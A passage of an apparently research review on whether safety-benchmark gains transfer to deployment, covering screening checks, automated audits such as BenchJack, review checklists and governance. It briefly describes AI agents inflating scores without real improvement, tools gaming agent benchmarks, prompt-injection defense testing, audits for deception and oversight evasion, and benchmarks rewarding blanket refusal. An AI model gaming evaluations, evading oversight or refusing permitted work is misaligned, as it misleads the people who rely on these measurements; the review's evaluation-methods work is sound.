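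### Why safety scores may behave differently

These results are good evidence against treating reuse of a test set as a reliable sign of failure. They give less reason to dismiss the other signs, partly because the new test data for Kaggle and ImageNet came from the same sources as the old. A safety benchmark usually stands in for something much less like itself, such as a year of public use.

The type of tuning also differed. ImageNet researchers mostly used test scores to choose between models that had learned from separate training images. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment could invent training methods to raise one score, and that gain did not transfer. The feature "tuning on test-like data" covers both cases, so it may predict failure better if a reviewer also records what the developers tuned and how much they could change.

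Accuracy is also harder to raise with a trivial strategy. A classifier can't get a high score on ImageNet by giving the same answer every time, but a model can do very well on some safety benchmarks by refusing everything. Safety test sets are often small. AdvBench has 520 prompts and R-Judge has 571 records, far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest.

### Old conversations and current failure rates

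A safety test can also hold up better than its design would suggest. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in use. There were good reasons to doubt that it could. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and came from volunteers who got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

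The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each. An AI judge then checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. For comparison, the researchers estimated the rates of the same misbehavior from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

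The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. For example, if the rate predicted from WildChat was 30 cases per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would put the true rate at 10 or 90. For 95% of the predictions, the error was less than a factor of about 11. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so the predictions were accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

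Ranking models by safety is a harder test for WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of misbehavior, both on WildChat and in real use. Across 18 categories, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, which is very unlikely to be due to chance but low enough that many pairs of models would be in the wrong order. In a related analysis of three models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

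The worst predictions were for six categories related to agentic work, such as misreporting what the model had done or promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since few predictions were off by more than a factor of 11. Someone who had read the test conversations would have expected trouble in roughly these categories, because the conversations contain little agentic work. The mismatch between the test data and the use that mattered predicted the errors better than the age of the data did.

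Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Anthropic's Petri audit, which targets serious failures such as deception and attempts to escape oversight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

This result may mean that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior, which also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. It may instead mean that common faults, such as making things up or following bad instructions, largely determine Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare and serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which reading is right. Separate Petri scores for the most serious failures would help, because they should agree less with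 WildChat if the second reading is right. Either way, the comparison is between two stand-ins for behavior in use, so it can't show that either one predicts that behavior.

### What would settle the question

A proper test of the six features would have to include benchmarks that succeeded. It could work as follows:

1. Draw benchmarks at random from a broad list, such as the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed.
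2. Have two people independently record the six features of each benchmark without knowing whether its results held up.
3. Choose a target measure for each benchmark in advance, along with a definition of failure, such as a transfer ratio below 0.5.
4. Run the same methods and baselines on the benchmark and the target.
5. Compare failure rates with and without each feature, taking account of overlap, and check any resulting rule on new benchmarks.

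Such a study would need to be large to detect a weak predictor. If the feature were present in 80% of failures and 60% of successes, the study would need about 170 benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it were present in only 20% of successes, about 20 benchmarks would be enough.

The target measure is probably the hardest part. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a lack of clarity about how to deal with threats to validity outside the test. One verdict per benchmark may also be too coarse, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that construct validity held for concrete categories of harm but failed substantially for those that depend on norms or context.

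Medical researchers have done this kind of study for decades. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes an analysis by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies of diagnostic tests. Some studies recruited sick patients and healthy people separately, which tends to select very sick patients and very healthy controls. These studies overestimated the tests' performance about threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. A benchmark that takes its attacks from one source and its harmless prompts from another has much the same design.

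Other features have been harder to assess. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined research on whether trials exaggerate a treatment's benefits when the people judging the outcomes know who received it. Across 1,579 trials, the odds ratios (a measure of a treatment's effect) were about 18% more favorable without blinding. But trials that skip blinding may skip other precautions too, and in the one study that adjusted for this, the difference disappeared, though the estimate was imprecise. Comparing blinded and unblinded judgments within the same trials avoids this problem, and experiments that did so still found a difference of about 14%. Changing one feature of a benchmark at a time similarly separates that feature's effect from the effects of others.

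### The closest studies in AI

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, recorded the design features of 60 language-model benchmarks, good and bad, and tested six hypotheses about them. The outcome was saturation, not transfer. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it can no longer separate them. The study measured this with

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

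A value near 1 means that the top five scores are almost indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

Several supposed safeguards had no clear effect on saturation. Benchmarks with private test data were about as saturated as public ones, but only four were private, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Requiring free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference. Benchmarks with known quality problems were more saturated, but they were also older (51.5 months on average, compared with 30.9), so the problems may not have been the cause.

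Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and its number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The result for test size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises R and lowers the saturation score. The result for age is still a useful warning for research on transfer, since a feature may seem to predict failure only because it is more common in old benchmarks.

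Williams and colleagues come closest to a test with a target fixed in advance. They compared two ways of predicting whether each kind of disallowed content, such as hate or violent wrongdoing, would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model. Challenging Prompts is an existing benchmark of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In deployment simulation, the new model replies to a representative sample of recent conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their predictions after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the results. They analyzed two earlier releases in hindsight.

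Across the three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of 7 of these changes and deployment simulation predicted 12. One of the six changes Challenging Prompts missed was in violent wrongdoing. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the benchmark, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the benchmark, so it could not show any change.

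The sample is small, and only 4 of the 13 changes come from the release with predictions fixed in advance. Challenging Prompts got 2 of those 4 right and deployment simulation got all 4. But overall, deployment simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The comparison suggests that prompts chosen for difficulty are a poor guide to changes in ordinary use, but choosing prompts this way is not one of the six warning signs, and all the models came from one company.

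## Which checks can be run before a benchmark is adopted?

Nobody yet knows how well the six warning signs predict failure across benchmarks, but a reviewer can measure how strongly a particular benchmark shows each sign and how much that sign could distort a score. A screen is a check run for this purpose before a benchmark is adopted.

The table gives at least one check for each warning sign. The flags are rules of thumb, because no study has established which cutoffs predict a failure to transfer.

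| Check | Warning sign | Input | Output | Rough cost | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-blind classifier | Surface cues | Answers and their labels | Accuracy or AUC without the questions | Minutes on a laptop | Lead over guessing is as large as the gains people want to measure |
| Dataset-identity classifier | Single fixed pair | Items, labels and sources | How recognizable the source is, and how well it predicts the label | Minutes | Both are high |
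| Random against whole-family holdout | No held-out families | Items grouped by family, and a standard method to train | Drop in score when a family is left out | One training run per family | Drop is larger than the gains people want to measure |
| Trivial and tuned baselines | Weak baselines | Items, scoring rule and a standard method | Scores to beat | Minutes for trivial rules, about 20 training runs for tuning | A trivial rule rivals real methods, or tuning adds many points |
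| Correlation with capability | Weak baselines | Results from 20 or more models | Rank correlation | Running every model on the benchmark | High correlation, if people will compare different models |
| Model trained on test-like data | Tuning on test-like data | Imitation items, an open model and held-out measures | Transfer ratio | A fine-tuning run and several evaluations | Ratio near zero |
| Attack-strength test | Adversaries that do not adapt | A finished defense and the attack used to test it | Share of planted weaknesses found | About one more round of attacks | The attack misses many of them |

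### Checks that need only the dataset

A question-blind classifier takes four steps:

1. Delete the questions and reduce each answer to simple measurements, such as its length and number of negations.
2. Divide the items into five parts, keeping all the answers to a question together.
3. Train the classifier on four parts, test it on the fifth, and rotate until it has labeled every answer.
4. Repeat the procedure many times with the "right" and "wrong" labels swapped at random within pairs, to see what scores chance produces.

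Namjoo and colleagues used 10,000 random swaps for their main tests. They also prefer AUC to accuracy, because when one label is much more common than the other, a classifier can be highly accurate just by giving that label. This fully explained the high accuracy on two of the benchmarks they examined.

For the dataset-identity check, the reviewer trains a classifier to recognize which source an item came from. A high score is not a problem in itself, since emails will always look like emails. It becomes one when the source also gives away the label. The reviewer can calculate how often someone who knew only the source would be right:

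source-only accuracy = Σ nₛ × max(pₛ, 1 − pₛ) ÷ N

Here nₛ is the number of items from source s, pₛ is the share of them that are positive, and N is the total number of items. Suppose a benchmark has 300 jailbreaks, 300 harmless emails and 200 prompts from a source that is half malicious. Predicting each item's label from its source would be correct for 300 + 300 + 100 of the 800 items, or 87.5%. If a benchmark has one source for each label, the figure is 100%, so no calculation is needed.

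Testing trivial rules also requires only the dataset, and the best rules to try depend on the task. For benchmarks that test whether a model can find the step at which an AI agent went wrong, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines rules that use only a step's position in the record. On one set of 34 failed runs from an airline task, the highest possible score for such rules was 0.88. The study could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The remaining labels follow a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the label almost always marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step is nearly always right. When the study scored only failures with a verified step, the highest possible score fell to near chance.

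These checks can show that a cue exists, but not that models use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. The paper then tests whether models use a cue by editing the record of an agent's run so that the cue moves while the error stays where it was. If a model changes its answer, the cue must be responsible. A reviewer could test a flagged safety benchmark the same way, for instance by lengthening the wrong answers without changing what they claim.

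### Checks that need models

A reviewer can compare random and whole-family holdout by testing one standard method on a random sample of items and then, with the same settings, on each left-out family in turn. The difference between the scores estimates how much familiar data raises scores on the usual random test. Fomin reports that each round takes minutes with a simple linear classifier, but warns that the computation could be prohibitive for methods that require fine-tuning a large model. A reviewer can avoid most of that computation by using the simple classifier as a stand-in, though a larger model might exploit different cues.

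The size of the drop matters only relative to the gains people will claim. A benchmark with a single pair of datasets has no family to leave out, so the reviewer has to find a third dataset first.

A tuned baseline can be informative before there is a new method to compare it with. A reviewer can run the standard method with its default settings, tune it over about 20 trials without using the test data, and compare the scores from before and after tuning. The benchmark's designers can then publish the tuned score as the one to beat.

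The capability check ranks at least 20 models twice, by general ability and by score on the new benchmark. A high correlation between the two rankings is a reason for caution when comparing different models, but not when comparing two methods on the same model.

The most expensive of these checks tries to produce a failure to transfer on purpose:

1. Choose held-out measures, such as a broad audit, before training anything.
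2. Generate new items that imitate the benchmark's design, and train an open model to handle them well.
3. Train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text, as a control.
4. Score both copies on the benchmark and on the held-out measures, then divide the trained model's lead on the held-out measures by its lead on the benchmark.

This check deliberately recreates what happened with Anthropic's blackmail scenarios. A ratio near zero shows that developers could raise the score without improving safety, though other methods might improve both. A high ratio is reassuring only if the held-out measures look quite different from the benchmark. Otherwise, the model may have learned a format that they share.

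### Checks that need a finished method

An attack may fail because it was too weak. An attack's strength depends on the defense it faces, so no one can fully check that strength before the defense exists.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to test the attack itself. They planted a weakness in an image classifier and checked whether the attack found it. For each image, the test works as follows:

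1. Make many slightly altered copies, some well inside the amount of change that the rules allow and others right at the limit.
2. Keep the defended classifier's internal layers, but replace its final layer with one trained to tell the two groups of copies apart. The copies at the limit now get a different answer from the original image, so at least one successful attack certainly exists.
3. Run the original attack on this modified classifier and record whether it succeeds.
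4. Run a random search with about the same number of attempts, to see how easy the planted weakness is to find.

An attack passes the test if it finds the planted weakness in at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search. The researchers applied the test to 13 published defenses whose original evaluations were flawed, and it flagged 11 of them. Two of those 11 had not been broken before. For one of the two, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because of an error in the evaluation code. When the researchers corrected the attack and ran it for longer, the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

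One of the two misses happened because the evaluators had given a working attack the wrong labels, which a test of the attack alone can't reveal. The other happened because random search found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so even a poor attack could pass.

The test also flagged 4 of the 13 stronger attacks that had broken these defenses. If we count those four as false alarms, a flag multiplies the odds that an evaluation is flawed by about 2.75 (11/13 divided by 4/13), which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The true figure may be higher, because some of the four attacks probably could have been stronger.

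Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, looked for symptoms in the way an attack runs. Their six indicators flag an attack if:

- it cannot calculate the gradient it relies on
- the error it is trying to change varies erratically around the image
- it finds a successful input but then returns a different one
- it is still making progress when it stops
- it beats a simplified copy of the defense but not the defense itself
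- it fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image

The last symptom is especially telling, because with no limit an attacker could replace the whole image.

All seven flawed evaluations the researchers examined triggered at least one indicator. After the researchers fixed the problems, the defenses' robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. Two sound evaluations triggered no indicators. Evaluations of six newer models all triggered the last indicator. The researchers call those evaluations unreliable, but they did not show that the reported robustness was too high. They also warn that an attack that triggers no indicator may still be weaker than another attack.

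Both methods were designed mainly for attacks on classifiers, but planting a weakness should also work for language models. A tester could switch off a prompt-injection filter for one known type of message and check whether the attack finds the gap. The benchmark's designers can run this check on an existing defense before adoption and require it with every later submission.

### Automated audits

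Since 2025, researchers have also used AI models to look for faults in benchmarks. Most of these audits cover broken instructions, wrong answer keys and unfair scoring, which overlap only partly with the six warning signs. But the audits provide some of the best evidence on how reliable a screen can be.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, scoring script and software setup. Experts had independently identified 24 problems in 50 bioinformatics tasks. The best single model found 13 of them and five models together found 20, for less than $15. All five also found a problem the experts had missed, a reference solution that dropped two samples even though the instructions didn't mention this.

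The five models produced 383 findings, so the audit still needed people to sort them. The researchers took less than an hour to go through the 272 that did not match an expert's finding. After they merged duplicates, five likely inconsistencies remained.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit of 168 benchmarks, 22 of them on safety and alignment. Safety benchmarks did worst, with a major problem in 42.2% of their tasks, compared with 25.7% of all tasks. About half of the problems in safety benchmarks concerned scoring, such as unreliable AI judges.

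These figures include false alarms. When people checked 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and partly confirmed another 18%. Rates also vary widely within the safety average. The audit flagged 1 of 48 tasks in Open-Unlearning and 176 of 200 in SeCodePLT. The safety category also includes BenchmarkCards, a format for documenting benchmarks rather than a test of models, and the audit flagged 197 of its 200 entries.

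Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran some audits twice, once with only the task files and once with records of agents attempting the tasks. On average, the audits of the files alone caught 53% of the major problems found with the records. A review done before any agent has attempted the tasks could therefore miss around half of the major problems that a trial run would reveal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested scoring more aggressively with BenchJack, a tool that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks and identified 219 flaws. The researchers then alternated between finding and repairing flaws on four benchmarks without fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to less than 10%. Since the same tool guided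 the repairs and measured their success, a different tool might still find exploitable flaws.

### What a passed check leaves open

A classifier that sees only the answers can't detect cues that depend on the question. Suppose that half of a benchmark's questions contain the word "safe", and the longer answer is always right for those questions, while the shorter answer is always right for the rest. A classifier that saw only the answers, or only the questions, would do no better than chance. But a model that saw both could get every item right by checking for that word and comparing lengths.

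Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets on this principle, then found a milder case in a real dataset, SNLI. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the classifier solved 15% of the items that had seemed to require real understanding.

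In one example, the word "camera" helped the classifier decide that a boy was not crying. Feng and colleagues count the word as an exploitable pattern because it looks useless to a person. The inference could be fair, since people usually smile for cameras, but the test was supposed to require much more than that.

Benchmark builders can also tune a benchmark to pass a check they know about. SWAG, a commonsense test, used wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, but BERT, a stronger language model, then solved the test easily. Audit-Prune, the repair method for TruthfulQA, has the same weakness.

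A benchmark that passes one check can still fail another. Namjoo and colleagues compared Audit-Prune with AFLite, an older method that removes the pairs that are easiest to predict from a language model's internal representations of the answers. Both methods kept 476 pairs, and the six-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.528 on the Audit-Prune set and 0.603 on the AFLite set. The comparison favors Audit-Prune because it used those same six features to choose the pairs. A reviewer should therefore use at least one check that the builders did not have when they cleaned the data.

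The cutoff can also change a check's result. On TruthfulQA, Audit-Prune keeps 401 pairs with an AUC limit of 0.51, 476 with 0.53 and about 600 with 0.60. Namjoo and colleagues chose 0.53 because the remaining cues were then at the edge of what their test could detect, not because gains transfer better at that level. In Fomin's measure, the share of a classifier's leading features that are dataset shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56%, depending on the cutoff.

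Statistical significance is a poor cutoff by itself. A question-blind score of 52% is less than one standard error above chance on 400 two-way items but 2.5 standard errors above chance on 4,000. A rule based only on significance would therefore flag the larger benchmark and pass the smaller one, even though the cue is equally small in both. Running many checks also produces more false alarms. If seven independent checks each had a 5% chance of flagging a sound benchmark, about 30% of sound benchmarks would get at least one flag.

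### Screening an invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, 100 each on medicine, money, household chemicals and online security. Each item shows a user's request for advice and two possible replies, and the model has to pick the safer one.

A question-blind classifier picks the right reply in 256 items, or 64%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

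The score is 14 points above chance, which is 5.6 standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Knowing 28% of the answers and guessing the rest would give the same score. People hope to detect gains of about 5 points with the benchmark, so a cue worth 14 points is large enough to flag.

The reviewer next looks at where the replies came from. In 240 items, a person wrote the safe reply and a language model wrote the unsafe one. In the other 160, the same person wrote both. Someone using only authorship to choose between replies would get all of the first 240 right and half of the other 160, or 80% overall. The question-blind classifier was right on 173 of the 240 mixed-author items (72%) and 83 of the 160 single-author items (52%), so almost all of the cue comes from the difference in authorship, which the builders can fix.

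The remaining checks give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the longer reply | 61% |
| Small trained classifier, random holdout | 88% |
| Same classifier, whole topic left out | 79% |
| Standard safety training, default settings | 76% |
| Standard safety training, tuned | 84% |
| Correlation with capability, 20 models | 0.75 |
| Open model before and after training on imitation items | 70% to 92% |
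| Same model's rate of safe replies when it writes its own | 60% to 63% |

Scores drop 9 points on unfamiliar topics, which is more than the gains people want to measure, so the benchmark should report a separate score for topics left out of training. Tuning raises the standard method's score by 8 points to 84%, which is the baseline a new method has to beat. With only 20 models, the true correlation between score and capability could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.9. Even a correlation of 0.45 is a reason not to credit a larger model's score to safety work.

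Training on the imitation items raised the benchmark score by 22 points and the rate of safe written replies by 3 points, while training a control model on unrelated text changed neither measure. The transfer ratio is 3/22, or about 0.14. If the writing test has 1,000 prompts, a 3-point change is within sampling error of zero. The attack-strength test doesn't apply because the benchmark has no defense or attacker.

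The reviewer now has four options:

- **Adopt** the benchmark as it is, if any distortions are small compared with the gains people want to measure. Here they are not.
- **Repair** it, if the fault has a known source. The builders could have one person write both replies for the 240 mixed-author items. Keeping only the 160 single-author items would be cheaper, but the standard error would rise to about 4 points, too much to detect a 5-point gain reliably.
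- **Restrict the claim**, if the benchmark is still useful for a narrower purpose. It could compare training methods on the same model, provided that none of them used similar items.
- **Reject** it, if the intended use depends on something that the repairs can't provide.

If the benchmark will be used for research on training methods, the reviewer should ask for the repair, repeat the checks with a different question-blind classifier, and then adopt the benchmark with the restricted claim. If a company will use the benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release, the reviewer should reject it, because a developer could raise the score by 22 points while barely changing the advice the model writes.

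## Would reviewing benchmarks before adoption work in practice?

No one can demand repairs to a real safety benchmark or reject it outright, as the reviewer in that invented case could. Researchers release a dataset with a paper, and it becomes a standard test if enough other people report scores on it.

### Who could require the checks

Conferences could review benchmarks before adoption fairly easily, because most benchmark builders want to publish. But conferences also want results that others can reproduce, which can conflict with protecting a test, because developers can train on released test data. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, strongly encourages builders to release their data.

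Government institutes that run tests could refuse to use unreviewed benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a software framework for evaluating language models. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) rated GPQA twice as highly as MMLU in *BetterBench*, but found that Inspect included both. An institute that assembles such a collection already has to choose benchmarks, so it could review them before choosing. Four of the AI Security Institute's staff also helped write guidance on building tests of AI agents (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*).

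The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* in 2026. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so companies must follow its guidance only if a law or contract requires it. Reuel and colleagues suggest government contracts and legislation as ways to standardize how companies report benchmark results.

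### A checklist from 210 safety benchmarks

Any of these bodies would need a checklist. The most relevant one comes from Yu and colleagues, who based it on their review of 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that their builders defined in advance, using predetermined prompts or triggers. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by generating attacks automatically. Only two could reveal an unforeseen risk.

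The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which count a mildly rude reply the same as instructions for a weapon. Only 34% state which risks they leave out. One researcher classified the benchmarks and another checked the results. Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative rather than precise.

These figures don't show how many of the 210 benchmarks would mislead anyone about a safety gain. A pass-or-fail rate can be adequate for comparing two filters, and 89% of them use fixed data, as ImageNet did. Missing information about excluded risks is a more direct problem, because readers can't tell whether the risk they care about was tested.

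The checklist has 37 items, each marked as low, medium or high effort. The table compares it with the six warning signs.

| Warning sign | Closest items on the checklist | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single fixed pair of datasets | Treat distribution shift as a safety problem | Partial: does not ask for a third dataset |
| No held-out shift families | Same item | Partial: does not ask builders to hold out whole families |
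| Tuning on test-like data | Detect test items in training data; track how long the test stays valid | Partial: could miss new items that imitate the test |
| Adversaries that do not adapt | Look for new risks, for example by red-teaming; plan updates | Partial: attacks need not target the defense under test |
| Surface cues | Measure how scores change when prompts are reworded | Slight: no test with the questions hidden |
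| Weak baselines | None | None |

A benchmark could therefore satisfy all 37 items on the checklist even if a classifier that never sees the questions can pass it and its published gains depend on a badly tuned baseline. The checklist works well for other purposes, such as making builders say whose values define harm, but a body that wanted to predict transfer would have to add the technical checks.

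Yu and colleagues tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and did not address the other 15, including those on distribution shift and on test data leaking into training. Nobody compared this result with a target measure, so it doesn't mean that gains on AIR 2024 fail to transfer.

### How the reviews compare

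Other reviews have the same gap. The table includes BenchRisk, the rating system that McGregor and colleagues developed.

| Review | What it checks | Benchmarks covered | A main result | Did anyone test whether higher-rated benchmarks transfer better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Coverage of risks, measurement of risk, links to real harm | 210 surveyed, 1 audited with the checklist | 81% test only predefined known risks | No |
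| BetterBench | 46 criteria for design, code, documentation and maintenance | 24 | 14 lack repeated runs or any measure of uncertainty | No |
| BenchRisk | 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and 196 remedies | 26 | All 26 carry significant risk in at least one of five areas | No, but a small check compared one rating with progress on 7 benchmarks |
| Bean and colleagues | Whether a test measures what it claims to | 445 | 53.4% of articles offer evidence of construct validity | No |

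BetterBench touches on two of the warning signs. Its criteria include reporting the score for random guessing and protecting test items from ending up in training data. Its ratings leave out whether developers can raise a score without improving the underlying ability, which is close to the definition of a failure to transfer. Reuel and colleagues discuss that problem separately, among considerations that depend on context or are hard for outsiders to verify. They also leave out construct validity, which they think would require detailed analysis by experts in each field.

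BenchRisk comes closer to the mechanisms that inflate a gain. It gives each failure a severity and a likelihood between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

risk = severity × likelihood

One such failure is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune their systems to it. Its severity is 0.8 and its likelihood starts at 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark meant to inform business decisions, restricts how often developers can run it. The reviewers judged that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. AILuminate gets the difference, 0.56 points. These inputs are expert judgments, and nobody has measured how much the restriction reduces tuning.

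BenchRisk also covers surface cues, since one failure it lists is that prompts have known properties that allow an unrealistically high score. It accepts keeping the test set away from developers as one remedy. This makes the cues harder to exploit but doesn't remove them from the test.

Ratings from BetterBench and BenchRisk had no significant relationship. BetterBench gave MMLU 5.5 out of 15 and GPQA 11.0, while BenchRisk gave them 40 and 43 out of 100. The ratings differ partly because BetterBench rates benchmarks as research tools and BenchRisk rates them as evidence for deployment decisions. If a conference required a minimum rating, its choice of system could decide which benchmarks passed.

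Reviewers using the same system can disagree too. Five people separately applied BenchRisk to BBQ, a bias benchmark, and all five gave the same answer on 117 of the 196 remedies. Their agreement score was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. McGregor and colleagues expect builders who rate their own benchmarks to make fewer mistakes because they know details that outsiders don't, and they plan to accept those ratings without evidence. That may work for a voluntary system, but builders would have a reason to overrate their benchmarks if the ratings decided whether those benchmarks could be used.

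The small check in the table concerns longevity, BenchRisk's rating for how well a benchmark should hold up over time. Among the seven benchmarks, scores rose slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and that version has a high longevity rating. McGregor and colleagues say seven benchmarks are far too few for a conclusion. Slow progress may also just mean the puzzles are hard.

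A statistical approach could replace some of this judgment. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for patterns in benchmark scores. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, their results should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). This requires scores from many models, so it works better for reconsidering a benchmark already in use than for screening a new one. Benchmarks can also agree because they share a fault. For example, two tests that both reward denials would rank models alike even if neither measured truthfulness.

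### Agent benchmarks and the missing target data

Agreement between benchmarks is hard to interpret. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared the rankings of up to 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10. This measure of agreement is 1 when all the rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

Low agreement is partly expected because the four benchmarks cover three different risks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, but ten of the models had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them.

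The AgentDojo scores also need checking. Attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20, which did worst on two of the other benchmarks. The paper treats this as real vulnerability because the results were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. However, accidentally reversed scores would be just as consistent, and reversing the published AgentDojo scores raises W from 0.10 to roughly 0.5. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but the published W is weak support for the claim that safety benchmarks contradict one another.

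The paper's survey of 40 benchmarks gives a better idea of what a review could require. Only five test agents in realistic conditions, four with real software tools in an isolated environment and one on live websites. Another 34 use simplified sandboxes. Twenty-four of the 40 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses or fails every task could look perfectly safe.

To address some of these problems, the paper proposes an eight-item minimum reporting standard. Builders would have to report how often agents refuse harmless tasks and how closely safety scores follow general capability. Both items would help expose weak baselines, which the 37-item checklist misses.

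However, a review can't supply the most important missing evidence, which is a check of each benchmark against incidents in deployment. None of the 40 benchmarks has been checked this way, and the companies that run AI agents hold most of the data needed. A conference that required this check would block nearly every academic benchmark unless companies shared those data.

### What developers do with benchmarks after release

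The benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed described a wide gap between how they want people to use safety benchmarks and how people actually use them. They hoped benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and hold model developers accountable, but they often didn't know whether anyone was using theirs. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any company had adopted it.

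Those who worked in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and kept changing the tests as new problems appeared. One suspected that companies publicize safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

Only one of the five updated a benchmark regularly. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because updates took time and money and brought little reward. One said that suitable new data were hard to obtain.

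Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't represent the field. But if their experience is common, most builders may be willing to fix a benchmark only before it is adopted. A review of published benchmarks would then also miss many of the tests that companies use to make decisions, since companies rarely open their internal evaluations to outsiders.

### Rejecting weak scenarios before building them

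Builders can also review their own ideas before they have written any code. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V3AST-Bench*, did this for 212 tasks that test whether coding agents cause harm, for example by leaking a password or deleting protected files. Each task needs its own software environment and a program that checks for the harm, so building one costs far more than describing it. The review worked as follows:

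1. A language model proposes ten scenarios for one type of risk. Each proposal describes the task, the trap, a safe way to finish, a harmful way to finish, and the evidence that would tell them apart.
2. Another model scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on six qualities: realism, an accessible safe option, a single safety decision, unavoidable exposure to the risk, verifiable outcomes, and novelty.
3. Some faults lead to rejection whatever the score. These include an unrealistic workflow, the absence of any real risk, and a safe option that takes more effort than the harmful one.
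4. Of the rest, proposals with at least 24 points out of 30 survive, those with 18 to 23 go to a person, and those below 18 are discarded. People can overrule any of these decisions.
5. The researchers record why proposals failed and add recurring problems to the instructions for the next round.

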